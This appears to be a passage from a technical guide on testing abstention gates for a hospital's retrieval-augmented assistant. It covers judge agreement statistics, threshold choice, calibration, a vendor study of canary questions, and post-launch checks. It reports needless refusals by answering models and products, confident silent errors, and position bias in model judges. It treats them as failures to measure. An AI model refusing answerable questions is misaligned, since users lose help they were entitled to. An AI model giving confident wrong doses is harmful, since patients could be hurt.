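Graders should mark correctness against current authoritative sources, not the collection. Otherwise, the dose from the withdrawn kidney page would count as correct as well as faithful. They also need a rule for hedged responses. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, has a separate category for responses that decline and then answer anyway. In a safety test, the hospital should count these as answers, since a pharmacist may act on any dose they give.

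If a language model does the grading, people have to check it, and the share of matching verdicts is a poor guide to its quality. Suppose 90% of the assistant's answers are right. A judge that approves everything agrees with the pharmacists 90% of the time but never catches an error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match, and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. For the judge that approves everything, both are 0.9, so kappa is 0.

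*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges with human experts on which of two answers was better. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts 85% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Qwen 3 8B favoured answers in one position, which won about 69% of the time instead of half, even though it nearly always repeated its verdicts. Rankings also changed between tests, with Llama 3.3 70B falling from 5th to 20th.

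An organisation can correct for a judge's known errors. If the judge accepts a share $q_1$ of right answers, rejects a share $q_0$ of wrong ones and approves a share $\hat p$ of all answers, the estimated true accuracy is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If it approves 84% of a system's answers, the true accuracy is 90%. If it approves 48%, the true accuracy is only 30%. The same judge can therefore make a good system look worse than it is and a bad one look better. To estimate these two rates, people have to label some answers themselves. In one of the paper's examples, it took about 200 labels to get a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide.

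Those labels should come from answers that the gate would release, because confident errors may be harder for the judge to spot than errors in general. The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two systems are nearly tied, a small leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead.

Human labels can also be wrong. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, the author and the judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts at first, but on only 18 of 30 in a new sample after the author added a grading category. Five of the twelve disagreements were the author's mistakes. A check on a judge therefore applies only to the grading rules in use at the time.

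### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the hospital has labelled 1,000 questions and uses 500 to choose a threshold. With the gate off, the system answers 400 of those 500 correctly and 100 incorrectly. The table shows five possible thresholds, from strictest to none, with the total score for three values of $k$.

| Coverage | Released | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Score, $k=4$ | Score, $k=19$ | Score, $k=99$ |
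|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 1 | 99% | 95 | 80 | 0 |
| 40% | 200 | 4 | 98% | 180 | 120 | −200 |
| 60% | 300 | 12 | 96% | 240 | 60 | −900 |
| 80% | 400 | 40 | 90% | 200 | −400 | −3,600 |
| 100% | 500 | 100 | 80% | 0 | −1,500 | −9,500 |

With $k=4$, the hospital should choose 60% coverage, and with $k=19$ it should choose 40%. With $k=99$, no threshold in the table does better than switching the assistant off.

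Each additional answer a threshold releases should have at least a $k/(k+1)$ chance of being right. Selective accuracy above that level is not enough to justify the threshold, because it averages over all released answers. When $k=4$, the required accuracy is 80%. At 80% coverage, 90% of the answers are right, but only 72 of the 100 answers added since 60% coverage are right, so releasing those 100 lowers the score.

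The bottom row also matters because a gate can make a system less accurate. In Holdcroft and colleagues' study, the top-score gate lowered accuracy on one retriever, which only a comparison with the ungated system could reveal.

Many papers instead plot the error rate among released answers and call the result a risk–coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formal definitions and describes the area under this curve as a popular summary. This area averages over every level of coverage, including levels the hospital would never use.

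A threshold will usually look better on the questions used to choose it than on new ones, because the choice partly fits chance features of those questions. The second set of 500 questions gives a fairer estimate of the threshold's performance, provided the hospital doesn't adjust it after seeing the result.

### What AUROC hides

A gate can have a good AUROC and still be unable to reach a strict error target. Suppose the hospital's score measures only whether several sampled answers agree, and it tests 1,000 answers:

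| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All samples agree | 720 | 40 |
| Samples disagree | 80 | 160 |

The AUROC is 0.85, higher than for most of the scores in the studies above. But even the strictest possible gate releases all 760 answers on which the samples agree, and 40 of those (5.3%) are wrong. These are silent errors like the ones Julka counted, and no threshold on agreement can separate them from the 720 correct answers.

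Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found this problem in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On biomedical questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81 for Ministral 8B, but it could not bring the error rate down to 15% without withholding nearly every answer. Adding a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity lowered the AUROC to 0.79 but made low error rates achievable. Someone who picked the score by AUROC would have picked the worse gate, although with 150 test questions the difference between 0.81 and 0.79 could be chance.

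Their most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B on open-ended medical questions. The best score had an AUROC of 0.79, yet no threshold gave usable coverage at error targets from 5% to 30%. The model answered only 17% of the questions correctly, and AUROC does not reflect how common correct answers are.

Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend a more direct measure. For each target error rate, they choose a threshold on one set of questions, apply it to another set, and measure the difference between the target and actual error rates. They then average the differences across targets. The hospital needs only one target, so it can report the difference for that target.

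### What average calibration error hides

As a formula, with $|B_m|$ of the $N$ answers in confidence band $m$, expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose the assistant states 70% confidence in 900 answers, of which 70% are right, and 99% confidence in 100 answers, of which 80% are right. Confidence matches accuracy in the first group and exceeds it by 0.19 in the second, so the average calibration error is only 0.1 × 0.19, or 0.019. But a hospital with $k=99$ would release only the second group, and one in five of those answers would be wrong.

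Real models can have this pattern. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on completing proofs, and for almost all of them the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was largest where stated confidence was high or very high. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with a gap of only 0.008 in the top band. The paper gives the example of someone who risks $19 to win $1 because a model claims to be 95% sure. If the model is right 70% of the time, they lose an average of $5 per bet.

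Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a system can also get a calibration error near zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, which makes the confidence useless to a gate. They describe an alternative that doesn't reward this trick, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It is still an average over all answers, so the hospital also needs to check the answers above its threshold separately.

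Buyers will probably have to make these measurements themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### Three products and 18 canaries

The most detailed public test of abstention in commercial RAG products is *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, which Do Rosario and two colleagues published in August 2026. All three work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the three products tested. They collected one web page for each of 1,000 factual questions, loaded the same pages into each product and asked every question three times.

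For 18 questions, the page turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these as canary questions, which a system that answers only from its documents should decline. They ran 54 canary trials on each product.

| Product | Accuracy on all questions | Declined | Accuracy when answering | Canary trials answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) |
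| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered but behaved very differently when the documents lacked the answer. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose Gemini, which almost never declined to answer.

The researchers scored the products with $k=4$ and counted every canary answer as wrong, even if it was true. Gemini's score shows how this works. It answered 96.8% of questions correctly and 3.0% incorrectly. In addition, 33 of its 3,000 answers were true answers to canaries, and each of these moved from +1 to −4, a loss of five points:

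$$0.968-4\times 0.030-5\times\frac{33}{3000}=0.793$$

The ranking depends on the penalty and on that special treatment of true canary answers. The last column of the next table shows the results without the special treatment.

| Product | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=9$ | $k=9$, true canary answers count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| Gemini | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 | 0.698 |
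| CustomGPT.ai | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 | 0.665 |

CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini at a penalty of $k=9$, but only because the scoring deducts points for true canary answers. Without that deduction, Gemini stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai at every penalty tested and leads all three products at $k=1$, with 0.938 against OpenAI's 0.929.

There is a reasonable case for the rule. Gemini gave 53 canary answers, and 20 of them (38%) were false, compared with about 2% of its answers to other questions. The canary questions were about public facts, some of which the model had learned in training. It is unlikely to have learned a hospital's internal rules, so the share of false answers there could well be higher, although the study didn't test private documents. The case against the rule is that a true answer does the user no harm. An organisation should decide which view fits its purpose before it sees the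 scores.

OpenAI's and Gemini's products also received an instruction to decline if the documents lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai's didn't, because its platform doesn't accept such an instruction with each request. The researchers discovered this afterwards. The missing instruction probably worked against their own product, which still declined most often. They released their records for others to check, and their product didn't come first, but a vendor's choice of test and scoring rule still deserves some caution.

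The canary results clearly separate Gemini from OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai, but not those two from each other, since the difference between them is only 4 questions against 3.

### How many questions are enough

A test with no failures can still leave room for a high failure rate. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

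$$r=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A product that declined all 18 canaries could still answer about one in seven similar questions. Asking each canary three times doesn't give 54 independent trials, because a product that answers a question once will usually answer it again. CustomGPT.ai failed on 3 of 18 questions, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 41%.

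For $k=99$, the hospital needs an error rate of at most 1%, and showing this takes about 300 released answers without an error. If one of the answers is wrong, it takes about 470. At 20% coverage, 300 released answers would take 1,500 test questions, and each department that needs its own threshold would need its own set of questions.

The hospital can use the same arithmetic to choose a threshold. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that no more than 5% of released answers are wrong. In the earlier table, the threshold with 60% coverage has an observed error rate of 4%, but 12 errors in 300 answers are consistent with a true rate of up to 6.4%. The threshold with 40% coverage has 4 errors in 200 answers, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.5%, so the hospital should choose that one.

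When many thresholds are checked this way, one may pass by luck. *I-CALM* (2026) addresses this by testing them in an order fixed in advance, from stricter to looser, and stopping at the first that fails. The strictest thresholds can fail because they release too few answers to prove anything, so the method starts from several points along the scale and requires stronger evidence at each.

### Counting needless refusals

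A gate that blocks everything lets no wrong answers through, so the test also has to measure how often the system declines questions that the documents can answer. The figures in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* imply that this rate is about 10% for CustomGPT.ai, 2% for OpenAI and well under 1% for Gemini.

Recording why each refusal happened helps show what to fix. In 89% of CustomGPT.ai's needless refusals, the search had returned no sources, so better search might fix most of them. In the rest, the product had sources and still declined to answer, which suggests that the model or its instructions are too cautious. A looser threshold would fix neither problem, because it helps only when the system drafted a right answer and the gate withheld it. Running the system with the gate off shows how often that happens.

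Answering models also vary in how often they refuse without a gate. *LIT-RAGBench* found that Qwen3-235B, one of the larger open models, declined to answer 12% of the questions for which the supplied text had enough information. If a model already declines this often, adding a gate may reduce coverage by more than its benefits justify.

### After launch

A test result applies only while the system and its questions stay similar to those tested. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which sets thresholds with an upper limit on error, states this as a formal assumption.

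Commercial models can change without notice. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, one test case got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs. Six days later, three more runs all gave the opposite answer, although the author had set the model to vary as little as possible. The hospital should therefore rerun a fixed set of canaries and ordinary questions on a schedule, and after any change to the model, prompt, search method or documents. A new department needs its own test and probably its own threshold.

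Staff also need to grade a random sample of live answers, both released and withheld, because users may not notice a confident error. If pharmacists check 60 released answers a week and find no errors, each week's sample rules out only error rates above about 5%. Five such weeks would lower that limit to 1%, but only if nothing important changed in the meantime. For the most dangerous questions, such as doses in kidney failure, the hospital can't wait that long and should have a pharmacist check every answer before anyone acts on it.
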